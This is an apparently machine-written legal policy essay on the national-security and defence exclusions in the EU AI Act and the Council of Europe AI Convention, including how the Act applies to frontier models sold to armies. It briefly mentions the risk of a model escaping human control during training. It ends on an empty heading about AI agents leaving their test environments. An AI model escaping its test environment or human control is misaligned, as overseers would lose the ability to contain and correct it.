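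According to Forde (2021), in *Council of Europe at 72*, the clause excluding national defence distinguished the Council of Europe from other post-war organisations, protected the role of the new military alliances and reassured neutral states that did not want to join one. It was first tested in 1950, when Winston Churchill used the Council's assembly to call for a European army. The Committee of Ministers replied that decisions on national defence were outside the Council's remit.

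Governments have read the clause narrowly since then. Military spending, weapons and alliances remain largely taboo, but the organisation regularly deals with human rights in wartime, including in Chechnya and eastern Ukraine. A 1993 attempt to revise the Statute, which might have softened the clause slightly, failed, but Forde thinks practice has made a revision unnecessary. Forde wants the Council of Europe to do more about conflicts, so this is an advocate's reading, but the organisation's other treaties support it.

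### Treaties that already cover security agencies

The European Convention on Human Rights applies to intelligence services in all 46 member states. Under Article 8, a government may interfere with private life to protect national security if doing so has a basis in law and is necessary in a democratic society. The European Court of Human Rights gives governments some leeway in judging what is necessary, but decides for itself whether they have exceeded it.

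The European Court of Human Rights reviewed Britain's bulk interception of internet traffic in *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), a case that followed Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance. British intelligence used search terms to pick out intercepted messages for analysts to read. The Court accepted that a state may use bulk interception to protect national security, but it found that the British system violated the right to privacy for three reasons. A government minister approved the warrants, rather than someone independent of the government. Applications for warrants didn't have to state what kinds of search terms the agency would use. And analysts needed no prior internal authorisation for search terms linked to a particular person.

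These requirements govern how an intelligence service runs a partly automated system, and they look much like AI regulation. If a model took over choosing which messages to read, a court would presumably ask similar questions about who approved it and what it was searching for.

The Court can also question whether national security is involved at all. In *C.G. v. Bulgaria* (2008), Bulgaria had expelled a man as a national-security threat on the basis of alleged drug dealing. The Court held that governments can't stretch the term national security "beyond its natural meaning", as Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou note.

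The Council of Europe's data protection treaty is a closer model for a law on technology. Governments agreed a modernised version, Convention 108+, in 2018. It applies to data processing in the public and private sectors and has no general exemption for security agencies. Article 11 permits exceptions to particular duties for national security and defence if they have a basis in law, respect the essence of fundamental rights and are necessary and proportionate. Security agencies must also remain under independent and effective supervision. In 2025, Convention 108+ still lacked the ratifications it needed to enter into force, so it is better evidence of what governments thought they could lawfully agree to than of how such rules work in practice.

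CINGO, which represents international non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe, wanted the AI treaty to follow this pattern. CINGO's *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023) proposed either leaving national security out of the treaty or listing it as a ground for restricting particular rights. It noted that the main UN human rights covenants also treat national security as a ground for restrictions. In reply to the argument that existing human rights law would apply anyway, CINGO pointed out that the European Convention doesn't bind countries such as the United States, Canada and Japan.

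EU governments could have accepted a treaty that covered national security. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union divides responsibility between the EU and its members, and doesn't stop the members from making commitments about their own intelligence services. They had already done so in the European Convention on Human Rights, and in 2019 the Council of the EU authorised them to ratify Convention 108+. The difficulty was that the Commission wanted the EU to join the AI treaty alone, and separate membership for the 27 states would have solved that.

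Existing law therefore permitted the Convention's national-security exemption but did not require it, and the legal case for it is weaker than the case for the AI Act's exclusion. Governments might reasonably have feared that a new treaty would add paperwork and outside scrutiny to secret work that human rights courts already reviewed. That is a policy argument, and it is less convincing for countries not subject to such a court.

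The Statute may not have required all of the AI Convention's defence exclusion, although the two texts use matching words. The European Convention on Human Rights binds armies and has provisions on military service and war, and Convention 108+ covers data processing for defence. The Statute evidently doesn't prevent the Council of Europe from protecting people's rights against their own defence ministries. But the AI Convention also covers how developers design and test a system. Applying those duties to a targeting system would have come close to regulating weapons, which governments have treated as outside the Council's remit since 1949. The drafters probably had to avoid that, but they didn't have to exclude the software a defence ministry uses to sort soldiers' housing applications.

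## What do critics say is lost, and what do defenders reply?

Critics say the exclusions remove safeguards from the uses of AI that give governments the most power over people. Defenders reply that security work depends on secrecy and that other law still applies to it. Other law does apply, but most of it works after somebody has been harmed, whereas the AI Act and the Convention mainly require checks beforehand. The fear of abuse is still largely a prediction, and no government is publicly known to have relied on the AI Act's exclusion to defend a particular system since the first bans took effect in February 2025.

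### Which critics objected to the security exclusions

Critics of the Convention usually objected both that it was too lenient with private companies and that it let governments exempt their security work. Some objected only to the leniency toward companies.

On 5 March 2024, nine days before the talks ended, civil society groups published ECNL's *Open Letter to Council of Europe Member States* (2024). The signatories, including Access Now and AlgorithmWatch, asked governments to "unequivocally reject blanket exemptions regarding national security and defence". AlgorithmWatch counted more than 90 organisations that supported the letter. According to ECNL's *Council of Europe Conference of INGOs releases position on national security*, Access Now and AlgorithmWatch had also endorsed CINGO's 2023 position against a blanket exemption.

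The exclusions don't waive any of the safeguards already set in international, European and national law, so the letter's signatories overstate the problem when they object to "the unconditional waiving" of them. The European Convention on Human Rights, for example, binds intelligence services as it did before.

Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic member of parliament, collected several other statements for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly. As Ævarsdóttir (2024), in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, reports them, they differ a good deal on security:

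- The network of national human rights institutions, ENNHRI, wanted the Convention to cover national security, and mentioned surveillance and automated decisions about supposed threats.
- The Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights accepted that there could be exemptions, if they had a basis in law and were necessary and proportionate.
- Amnesty International rejected blanket exemptions for national security, defence, and research and development.
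- The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy watchdog, criticised the treaty's vague wording, its possible limitation to public authorities and its lack of outright bans.

The Supervisor's statement, as Ævarsdóttir summarises it, contains no objection to the national-security exemption. The Supervisor had representatives in the EU's delegation, which the Commission led.

### The Parliamentary Assembly's alternative

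The most specific counter-proposal is in Opinion 303, *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence*, which the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe adopted on 18 April 2024. The Assembly is made up of members of national parliaments and can advise on a treaty but not change it. It proposed deleting the defence exclusion and rewriting the national-security exemption to cover both subjects. A government could then restrict the treaty's provisions only if its activities were necessary to protect national security or defence and complied with international law.

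Ævarsdóttir, who drafted the opinion, based this partly on version C of the December 2023 draft. It would have restored the condition of lawful conduct that negotiators had softened into an "understanding", and required governments to justify what they excluded.

The Assembly's proposed amendment didn't specify who would judge whether a restriction was necessary. It also added no specific duty to report a restriction, even though Ævarsdóttir had complained that governments need not report their use of the national-security exemption.

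Ævarsdóttir was willing to compromise on private companies but wrote that she could not accept "a full exemption of national security". She also objected that the states-only drafting group had settled the scope at the very end, which left the full committee no time for real debate. A year earlier, Global Partners Digital's *First thoughts on the revised zero draft of the Council of Europe’s* (2023) had asked for the defence exclusion to be removed, or at least for wording that didn't mention national defence, but neither this request nor Ævarsdóttir's objections changed the outcome.

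In its submission to the Assembly, CINGO made probably the best argument against the Convention's exemption. According to the treaty's Explanatory Report, the Convention creates no new human rights obligations and only helps apply existing ones to AI. If so, CINGO argued, it is hard to see why governments needed an exemption from it for national security.

Defenders could answer that the Convention does add procedures, such as risk assessments and independent oversight. A secret service might reasonably find these a burden even if it respects everyone's rights. But defenders would then be conceding that the exemption removes procedures that might catch a bad system before it does harm.

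### Relabelling police and border work

AlgorithmWatch objects that "national security" is vague enough to cover face recognition in public places, AI at the border and the scanning of social media profiles. Governments could then avoid the rules by calling ordinary police or immigration work "national security".

The AI Act lists migration, asylum and border control among its high-risk areas, and the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report mentions border control among the ordinary public activities that the Convention covers. Those passages would make little sense if all border control counted as national security. Face recognition is harder to classify because one camera can serve several purposes, but under the AI Act a camera that also serves ordinary policing isn't used "exclusively" for national security.

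Social media monitoring would be the easiest activity to relabel as national security. Privacy International's November 2026 study, *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, mentions a US programme that reportedly used AI to review foreign students' accounts. Visas are normally an immigration matter, but this programme was reportedly looking for supporters of Hamas. If the United States joined the Convention, it could plausibly argue that the programme was "related to" protecting national security and therefore exempt.

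Courts can reject a false national-security label, but the government applies the label first, and a court gets involved only if someone finds out about the system and sues. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, points out that in times of high tension a state can define almost anything as national security.

Governments also have less need to relabel systems as national security than the critics suggest, because the AI Act already gives police and border officials a lot of room. Maggiore and colleagues note that the ban on emotion recognition applies to workplaces and schools but not to police or immigration authorities. Statewatch's *EU’s secretive security AI plans need critical democratic scrutiny, says new report* describes a grace period until at least 2031 for high-risk systems that EU and national authorities use. When France used AI cameras to monitor crowds at the 2024 Olympics, it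 passed a law to allow them and justified them as public security, without needing to mention national security.

### Evidence of the exclusion in use

*When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* (Prabu and Wisniak, 2026) looks at cases in four countries but gives no example of a government relying on the exclusion. Prabu and Wisniak both work for ECNL and want the exclusion narrowed, so they had every reason to publish one.

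The closest case is Hungary, which in 2025 made taking part in Pride events an offence and let police use face recognition to identify participants. ECNL and two other groups have urged the European Commission to take Hungary to court under the AI Act. Prabu and Wisniak report that Hungary had not invoked national security as of February 2026. Such a claim would have been weak, since the Court of Justice reserves that term for activities that could seriously destabilise a country.

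The cases from Spain and Serbia are about secrecy:

- **Spain** uses a program called BOSCO to decide who gets help with electricity bills. Civio, a campaign group, asked for the source code in 2018, and the government refused on national-security grounds. In 2025 the Spanish Supreme Court rejected that reason and ordered the government to provide access.
- **Serbia** introduced an algorithm for distributing social benefits under a 2021 law. When the country's equality commissioner asked to see it, the government refused, again citing national security.

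Neither government was relying on the AI Act. Both laws are older than the Act, and Serbia isn't in the EU. Refusing to publish code on national-security grounds also requires a smaller claim than exempting a system from the Act. To exempt an electricity-voucher program, a government would have to say that the whole system exists to protect the state, and I think that claim would fail. Still, the two refusals are decent evidence that governments will invoke national security where it hardly belongs.

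The French case differs because its national-security purpose is real. Since 2015 French law has let the intelligence services run algorithms over large sets of communications metadata to look for terrorists, and in 2024 parliament allowed an experimental algorithm to detect foreign interference. These systems are probably outside the AI Act already, but no one could tell from the public record, because a government doesn't have to declare that it is using the exclusion.

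The lack of a documented case is therefore only weak evidence that governments aren't using the exclusion, though it is some evidence that they aren't openly abusing it. Security agencies have also had few rules to avoid so far. The high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027, so until then the exclusion mainly frees these agencies from the bans. EU Monitor's copy of the proposal for the EU to join the Convention shows that the EU has officially cited the exclusion, but in an argument about treaty-making that didn't concern any particular system.

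### Private suppliers

Both exclusions depend on the purpose of the work, so they cover a contractor as fully as the agency that hires it. Korff (2022), in *Opinion on the implications of the exclusion from new binding European instruments*, written for ECNL, warned that links between companies and security agencies, such as exchanges of data, could become a way around EU law. Korff wanted the rules on those links to be drafted to prevent this.

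The AI Act's bans show how this could happen. A company may not build a face-recognition database by scraping photographs from the whole internet and sell it to the police. If it builds the same database only for an intelligence service, the ban doesn't apply. EDRi's *Potential loopholes in the AI Act could allow use of intrusive tech* describes this risk as banned systems being "resuscitated" or "recycled" for national security. (Data protection law might still stop the company, for the reasons in the 2020 rulings.)

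Defenders can reply that a security agency should be able to hire contractors without changing the rules for its own work. If the agency may keep its target list from regulators, it makes little sense to let them read the same list at the contractor's office.

The exclusion also doesn't free a company from the Act altogether. Finabel (2026), which promotes cooperation between European armies, calls the exclusion "duly justified" and notes that dual-use AI stays within the Act. That covers a fair amount of what security agencies buy. Privacy International reports, for example, that the British government gave its national-security investment fund another £330 million over four years to focus on dual-use technology. Britain isn't bound by the AI Act, but a company in the EU selling similar technology would have to comply for its civilian sales.

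The objection is therefore strongest for companies that build products only for security agencies. It also has some force for commercial products adapted for an agency, since the version regulators know about may differ from the one the agency uses.

The Convention's exemption probably matters less for suppliers than the critics fear, because a government can already choose not to apply the treaty's principles to private companies. It makes a difference mainly when a company acts on the government's behalf, because the treaty would otherwise cover that work in full.

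### Dangerous uses and the law that remains

From December 2027, the Act will require companies that sell software in the EU for ranking job applicants to test it, document it and design it so that a person can oversee it. Critics find it backwards that the Act will impose none of these duties on companies that sell software for choosing the targets of air strikes.

Opinio Juris adds that military technology often ends up in civilian use, sometimes unexpectedly. The AI Act does apply once someone sells a military system for civilian use, but by then the developer has made most of the important design decisions.

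Defenders answer that the AI Act is simply the wrong law for war, and that better-suited rules exist. The main ones are these:

| Rules | What they require | Who checks | Do they limit the risk of catastrophe? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| International humanitarian law | Attack only military targets, avoid excessive harm to civilians, take feasible precautions | Commanders, and sometimes courts afterwards | Only in armed conflict, one attack at a time |
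| Legal reviews of new weapons | Decide whether using the weapon would be illegal | The state itself | They should rule out weapons that nobody can control |
| Human rights treaties | Justify interference with rights; protect life against known dangers | Courts, usually afterwards | Possibly, for dangers the state knew about |
| National constitutions and parliamentary oversight | Varies by country | Courts and parliamentary committees | Not directly |
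| Voluntary military AI principles | Use AI lawfully, responsibly and reliably | Nobody | One US–Chinese understanding concerns nuclear weapons |

Humanitarian law is the strongest of these for software used in targeting. It already binds armies, and an army can't excuse an unlawful attack by blaming the computer. But it applies only in armed conflict, so it doesn't cover an intelligence service that watches its own population in peacetime. It also applies to each attack separately, so an army could comply every time and still run an AI programme with a substantial chance of a disaster that no commander intended.

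Weapons reviews come earlier, when a state develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires the state to decide whether international law would prohibit using it. These reviews could stop some catastrophic weapons. Humanitarian law prohibits weapons whose effects an army can't limit to lawful targets, so a reviewing lawyer ought to reject a cyber weapon that spreads by itself and attacks hospitals and power stations along with military networks.

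The review has two large weaknesses. The state reviews its own weapon and doesn't have to publish the result. And the duty covers weapons and ways of fighting, which leaves out a general-purpose model that an army trains for planning or research. If the danger is that such a model escapes human control during training, the army may never have had a reason to start a review. (The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, though it reviews weapons under its own rules.)

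Human rights law can require states to prevent harm. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had violated the right to life because officials knew that a rubbish tip near people's homes might explode and did too little about it. The Court required states to regulate dangerous activities. One could make the same argument about a dangerous government AI programme, and it would be the nearest thing in existing European law to a duty to limit catastrophic risk. However, the Turkish case reached the Court after 39 people had died, and a similar case would be much harder to bring over a disaster that had not happened yet, in a programme that the public didn't know about.

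Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, told Maggiore and colleagues that the AI Act's exemptions will have little practical effect, because national constitutions still protect fundamental rights. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, replied that oversight mostly "only kicks in after the violation has taken place". Van Brakel added that government AI often affects vulnerable people, who may be unable to complain or may not expect anyone to listen.

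The Spanish case supports both sides. A national court rejected a weak national-security argument without help from the AI Act, but it took seven years and a determined campaign group. Such a slow remedy is tolerable when a program makes mistakes about electricity vouchers, but it would be useless against a mistake that can't be undone.

Parliamentary committees can act sooner and see secret material, but they aren't always willing to restrain the intelligence services. Prabu and Wisniak report that France's parliamentary intelligence committee helped make the case for algorithmic surveillance by calling foreign interference an "omnipresent and lasting threat". In Britain, Privacy International found that new rules on AI continue to exempt the intelligence agencies from many requirements, and concluded that they use AI with "few guardrails". Its picture of what the agencies do is incomplete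 because it had to rely on leaks, procurement notices and official speeches, but the exemptions are on the public record.

Voluntary principles are the least demanding option. Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*, describes several steps from 2024. More than 60 states endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" at a summit in Seoul on responsible military AI, a committee of the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on the subject, and the United States and China agreed to emphasise human control over nuclear command. Romansky finds broad agreement on principles such as accountability and reliability, but a "chasm" between those principles and how systems are built in practice.

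The nuclear understanding stands out because it addresses a specific route to catastrophe. If both governments keep to it, neither will let an AI system launch a nuclear weapon without a human decision. It doesn't address the risk that an AI system gives bad advice to the person deciding, and neither government can easily check whether the other is complying.

Defenders are right that military AI isn't lawless, and humanitarian law suits targeting better than a product-safety regulation does. But none of this law sets a limit on the risk of catastrophe, and the parts that come closest either rely on a state to check itself or reach a court too late. Extending the AI Act's high-risk duties or the Convention to armies wouldn't have set one either, but it would have meant more testing and better records, which should make accidents somewhat less likely.

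Some of the critics' remedies would have gone much further. Korff argues that AI systems whose decisions nobody can explain violate the right to an effective remedy, because a person can't challenge a decision without knowing the reasons for it. Korff would therefore have banned the development and sale of unexplainable AI for military use, and applied the high-risk rules to the rest. Most modern AI consists of neural networks that developers can explain only in part, so the ban could have come close to leaving Europe without military AI while other countries kept theirs. Governments, unsurprisingly, didn't adopt the proposal.

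### Secrecy and operational need

Recital 24 does not explain the "operational needs" it cites, and Finabel, which supports the exclusion, mostly repeats the recital's legal grounds. But the practical case is fairly easy to reconstruct. A hostile service that learned which patterns a system looks for, or how often the system misses them, could train its agents to avoid detection. An army at war might also need to update a system overnight, without waiting for paperwork.

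These are good reasons for keeping some information from the public and for allowing exceptions in emergencies, but weaker reasons for having no rules. The AI Act puts police and border systems in a section of its database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. Lawmakers could have set up something similar for intelligence services, with security-cleared inspectors and even less disclosure. Inspectors do sometimes leak, and a service that depends on secrets from foreign partners may worry that those partners would stop sharing. But governments already accept these risks when judges and parliamentary committees review secret operations.

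At the opposite extreme, Korff wants independent experts to test AI systems continuously and outside scientists to have access to the results, the algorithms and the underlying data, with no exception for national security. This would be unworkable for a spy agency, since publishing the data could reveal who is under surveillance. Opinion 303 is more realistic because it lets a government restrict disclosure where it has to.

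Secrecy can also increase the danger it is meant to reduce. Romansky points out that when states hide what their AI can do, rivals find it harder to judge their strength and intentions. A government that overestimates an opponent's system may deploy its own before it is ready, and one that misreads an automated action may retaliate. Romansky recommends confidence-building measures, such as information exchanges and crisis hotlines, which let governments reassure each other without opening everything to inspection.

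### A pattern for other countries

Critics also worry that a national-security exemption could help authoritarian governments. Civil society groups gave this warning in September 2023, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). The Council of Europe promotes the treaty as a global standard, and countries outside Europe can join it. A government that joined could claim to follow the world's first AI treaty while exempting its security services, and its citizens might have no equivalent of the European Court of Human Rights to turn to.

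The clearest copying so far has happened within Europe. EU governments took wording for the AI Act's exclusion from the draft e-Privacy Regulation, then used the Act as a reason to exclude national security from the Convention. Opinio Juris likewise reports that the Commission lobbied to align the treaty with the Act on security and defence. Each text made the next exclusion look more normal. It is harder to tell whether governments elsewhere are copying the exclusion, because a state that wants to shield its intelligence services has little need for a European model.

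Defenders can reply that a narrower treaty attracts more members. Lamont (2024), in *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty*, writes that human rights treaties with stricter and less flexible terms tend to get fewer ratifications. Hoxtell reports that the Commission and many EU governments, including those of Germany, France and Spain, preferred broad membership to an ambitious text with few parties. A weak treaty that many countries join may also improve over time, as the parties get used to working together.

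That is a reasonable defence of the Convention's flexibility towards private companies, which the United States, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom all wanted. It is a much weaker defence of the national-security exemption. If Hoxtell's interviews are right, the United States wanted the Convention to cover national security, so the exemption can't have been needed to get it to sign. The governments that insisted on the exemption were mainly in the EU, and the European Convention on Human Rights already limited surveillance in all 27 member states.

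Negotiators could also have kept a reluctant country in without offering everyone an optional exemption. Ævarsdóttir quotes an open letter to the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, which argued that if the United States had trouble with some provisions, it should seek an exception for itself rather than ask every other country to give up safeguards. Likewise, any government that wanted its spies left out could have filed a public declaration, as governments must do about private companies. The others would then at least have known which parties had exempted their security services.

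The convention has also been slow to gain wider membership. In March 2024, Lamont doubted that the US Senate would ratify any major new human rights treaty, whatever it contained. The United States still hasn't ratified the convention.

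## Does the AI Act reach a frontier model that armies also use?

The AI Act usually covers a frontier model that armies also use, as long as the developer also offers it to the public in the EU. The Act puts duties on any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market. Selling the same model to an army doesn't remove those duties, though the army's own use stays outside the Act. It is much less certain whether the Act covers a model that a company builds only for classified work. A state laboratory that trains a model for its country's armed forces probably has no duties under the Act.

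### Why purpose is hard to pin on a model

The exclusion in Article 2(3) depends on why someone sells or uses an AI system. That test works for a targeting program, because its developer knew its purpose from the start. But the developer of a frontier model trains it on an enormous mix of text, images and code, and often learns only afterwards what it can do. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help a bank patch its network or help a military unit break into someone else's, and nobody has to choose between those uses before training it.

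The Act defines a system's "intended purpose" by what the provider writes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, so providers have some control over it. Dessislava Savova of the law firm Clifford Chance writes in CEE Legal Matters that a company whose customers put its general-purpose system to a high-risk use could argue that it never designed the system for that use and merely didn't prevent it. The company couldn't argue this if its own documents mentioned the use. A company that wanted the military exclusion would state in every document that the system is only for defence customers.

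*Mind the Gap* (2024), a paper on foundation models (another name for general-purpose models) in military intelligence and targeting, describes how armed forces are already repurposing commercial models. Each customer then decides what the model is for, long after training, so a single model can have a dozen purposes at once. If the model's capabilities make it dangerous, the danger is much the same for every purpose.

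### "AI systems" and "AI models"

The Act distinguishes between models and systems. A model is the trained network. A system is one or more models plus whatever lets people use them and lets the models act, such as a chat window, access to files or control of a drone. The chapter on general-purpose models puts its duties on the model's provider, whatever systems the model is used in.

The compliance firm Nemko Digital lists those duties. Every provider must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. This threshold does not depend on the model's purpose.

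The main clause of Article 2(3), in the current text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes "AI systems" and doesn't mention models. Two of the Act's other exemptions, for research and for testing, cover "AI systems or AI models". Lawyers normally assume that different wording has a different meaning. On that reading, an army's chat system is excluded, but the provider of the model inside it still has duties under the Act.

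The drafting history gives this reading some support. The Council's 2022 version of the research exemptions mentioned only systems, because the rules on general-purpose models didn't exist yet. When negotiators added those rules in 2023, they also added models to the research exemptions but not to Article 2(3). Lawmakers could have added them in the amending law of July 2026, but they left Article 2(3) unchanged.

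The drafters may also not have thought about it, or not have wanted to reopen the most delicate paragraph in the article. A government also has a decent argument under the competence clause, which isn't limited to systems. If the Commission demanded access to a model that an intelligence service was running, the government could argue that the demand interfered with its powers over national security, whether or not the main clause covers models.

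When a company is the provider, the better reading is probably that its model stays within the Act's scope. This reading regulates the seller and not the agency, as EU product law usually does. But few people have addressed the point directly, and no court has ruled on it. Modulos' *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI* states that the chapter on general-purpose models still applies to the model's provider when an agency uses generative AI exclusively for national security. Modulos sells compliance services, so its page is evidence of how practitioners read the Act, but little more.

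Academic lawyers are only starting to work through the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. The Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (April 2026) introduced the first scholarly commentary on them. The commentary's general editor, Christoph Winter, said that many of the most important provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation".

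### Three developers

| Developer | Duties on the model | Main uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A company sells one model to the public and to a defence ministry | All the duties for general-purpose models | How far the duties extend to events inside the ministry |
| A company makes a separate version for classified use | Probably the same, if the version comes from a public model | Whether Article 2(3) excludes a model trained only for the ministry |
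| A state laboratory trains a model and never places it on the market | Probably none | Whether the state's own use can count as placing it on the market |

If a company supplies the same model to armies and the public, it owes the Act's model duties from the model's first public release in the EU. If that release was before August 2025, the company has until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) summarises Commission examples in which a company places a model on the market by offering online access to it or by installing a copy on a customer's own computers. Going by those examples, delivery to a ministry's secure data centre would also count if the company had not already released the model elsewhere.

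A ministry that uses the model for military purposes has no obligations under the AI Act for that use. The provider must test the model for systemic risk, but may not have tested it with the ministry's data, tools and permissions, which can affect the model's capabilities.

The provider's duties and the military exclusion can conflict after an accident. Suppose the army uses the model to schedule shipments, and a malfunction shuts down a civilian port. Article 55(1)(c), quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to report "relevant information about serious incidents" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the model rules. But the Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction of an AI *system*, and the army's system is outside the Act. The ministry may also have classified everything about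 the accident, and the government would probably succeed in keeping the details secret. The provider would still know how its model had failed, and would find it hard to justify leaving that out of the risk assessment for the public version.

**A separate version for classified use.** A company can avoid the rules on AI systems by making a separate version for armies, but this works less well for the rules on models. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model's lifecycle begins with its main training run, and it remains the same model whatever the provider later does to it. If a company trains its public model further on intelligence reports and removes some of its refusals, the result still counts as the same model, and the provider's risk assessment ought to cover it. The guidelines aren't binding, and a company could reply that the Commission wrote them with ordinary product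 updates in mind.

If the ministry did the extra training itself, it would become a provider only by using more than about a third of the computing power that went into the original model. For a frontier model that is an enormous amount, so ordinary adaptation by an army creates no new duties for anyone.

The Act is hard to apply to a model that the company trains from scratch for the ministry. The company has supplied a general-purpose model to a customer in the EU for money, which on a plain reading is placing it on the market. Article 2(3) excludes the system around the model but doesn't mention the model itself. A lawyer for the company would say that lawmakers can't have meant to exclude a secret system and then let officials in Brussels evaluate the model it depends on. The company could add that the model isn't a systemic risk, because the Act's definition, which Paul, Weiss quote,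 requires a significant impact on the EU market, and a model with one customer has almost no reach. But the definition also counts foreseeable harm to public security and to society as a whole, which weakens this second argument.

A company whose customer is outside the EU may not need the security exclusion in Article 2(3). If an American company supplies a model only to the Pentagon, it hasn't placed that model on the EU market. The law firm Weil advises US providers that want to stay outside the Act to exclude use in the EU in their contracts. The Act's territorial limit probably matters more than the security exclusion for most frontier models that armies use today.

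*Mind the Gap* argues that commercial models give attackers new ways into military systems, and that it may be necessary to insulate military AI from those models. This may well be good security advice, but a ministry that followed it would, as a side effect, move from models that are clearly within the Act to models that may not be.

The Act's definition of a provider includes public authorities, so a state laboratory isn't exempt just because it is part of the government. But the duties for models begin only when a provider places a model on the market, and a laboratory that only uses its own model doesn't do that. Starting to use the model is "putting into service", which triggers duties for systems but not for models.

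Recital 97, in the preamble, complicates this. If a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. Purely internal processes are exempt, unless the use affects people's rights. A health ministry that trained a model and used it to assess benefit claims could therefore be covered. Under the recital's wording, so could an intelligence service that used its own model to sift through private messages. But the intelligence service has three further defences, any one of which would probably be enough: Article 2(3) excludes its system, the competence clause protects the government's powers, and a recital can't create a duty that the articles don't contain.

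### What defence contracts look like

All the leading American developers have defence customers. By July 2025 the US Defense Department had awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In June 2025 Anthropic had announced Claude Gov, a set of models only for US national-security customers, and said that these models refused less often when working with classified material. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that gives the forces and several related public bodies access to models from the Paris company Mistral. Mistral had also agreed in 2025 to develop models with Helsing, a German company that makes military software and drones.

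Mistral is close to the first developer in the table, since it sells general-purpose models to the public in the EU and also supplies a ministry there. Anthropic is closer to the second, since it makes Claude Gov for classified use. But Claude Gov's customer is in the United States, so the Act has little effect on it except through whatever it shares with the models Anthropic sells in Europe.

In early 2026, the US Defense Department and Anthropic disagreed over how the department could use Anthropic's model. The department wanted its AI suppliers to permit all lawful uses, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In late February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously reserved for firms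 linked to foreign adversaries. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department around the same time. Anthropic sued in March, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures later that month.

European law had no part in this, but a similar argument could arise in the EU. When the Act doesn't apply to an army's use of a model, the supplier's contract is one of the few remaining ways to restrict that use in advance. Providers also rely on usage rules to control the risks of their public models. Suppose a company tells the AI Office that its model is acceptably safe partly because the terms of service forbid cyberattacks, and then drops that term for a ministry. The Act doesn't make clear whether the company must then revise its risk assessment. It should have to if the assessment is about the model itself, but not if the assessment is only about the uses that the Act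 covers.

### The exemptions for research and testing

The Act also has two exemptions unrelated to security. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development work on a system or model before it is placed on the market or put into service, but does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, and this exemption can last for the model's whole life.

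The fullest analysis of the two is *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a paper for the Cambridge Commentary from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Pistillo reads Article 2(6) narrowly. The Act contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research but defines neither, so Pistillo borrows a similar distinction from EU chemicals law. Under that law, scientific research is done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research can take place in a full-scale factory. By analogy, training a small model with a deliberate flaw to study the flaw would be scientific research, but finding ways to train the next commercial model faster would not.

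The analogy has problems, some of which Pistillo points out. The Large Hadron Collider is clearly both scientific and large. Scientific research has a broad meaning in EU data protection law and includes privately funded work. And a discovery made out of curiosity may become part of a product within months.

Article 2(8) matters more for frontier developers, because they often use a model internally well before they release it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. The exemption could end when staff start using the model for their work or only when customers get it, and Pistillo argues for the earlier date. The Act defines putting into service to include supplying a system for the provider's own use in the EU, and staff nearly always use a model through a system. Once that system is put into service, Recital 97 treats the model as placed on the market.

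However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. The relevant use must also take place in the EU or produce output there, and most frontier developers do most of their research elsewhere. In general, Weil considers internal use out of scope unless the model is essential for providing a product or service or affects people's rights. The European Commission's *General FAQ* takes a similar position.

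That "unless" could matter, because if an unreleased model writes much of the code for a company's next product, one could fairly call it essential for providing that product. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house.

### How the exemptions add up

Suppose a company wants to supply only a European defence ministry. It spends eight months training a model in the United States, which Article 2(8) exempts. Its American researchers then use the model in experiments for half a year, which is outside the Act unless Pistillo's argument succeeds and there is some link to the EU. Finally, the company installs the model at the ministry as part of a military system, which Article 2(3) excludes. If the company also successfully argues that Article 2(3) covers the model itself, the Act will never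 have applied to the model.

Each exemption also covers some cases that the other doesn't. A civilian firm that tests a drone-control system over a real town can't rely on Article 2(8), because that exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions. An army that runs the same test can rely on Article 2(3), because it is using the system for a military purpose. Article 2(3) doesn't mention models, but Article 2(8) covers them while they are still in development.

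Once a provider releases a model with systemic risk to the public in the EU, it must assess and reduce the model's risks over its entire lifecycle, including, as Pistillo notes, the development before release. The Act therefore gives a developer a reason to behave as though these duties already applied, but only if it expects to release the model one day.

### The agents that left their test environments

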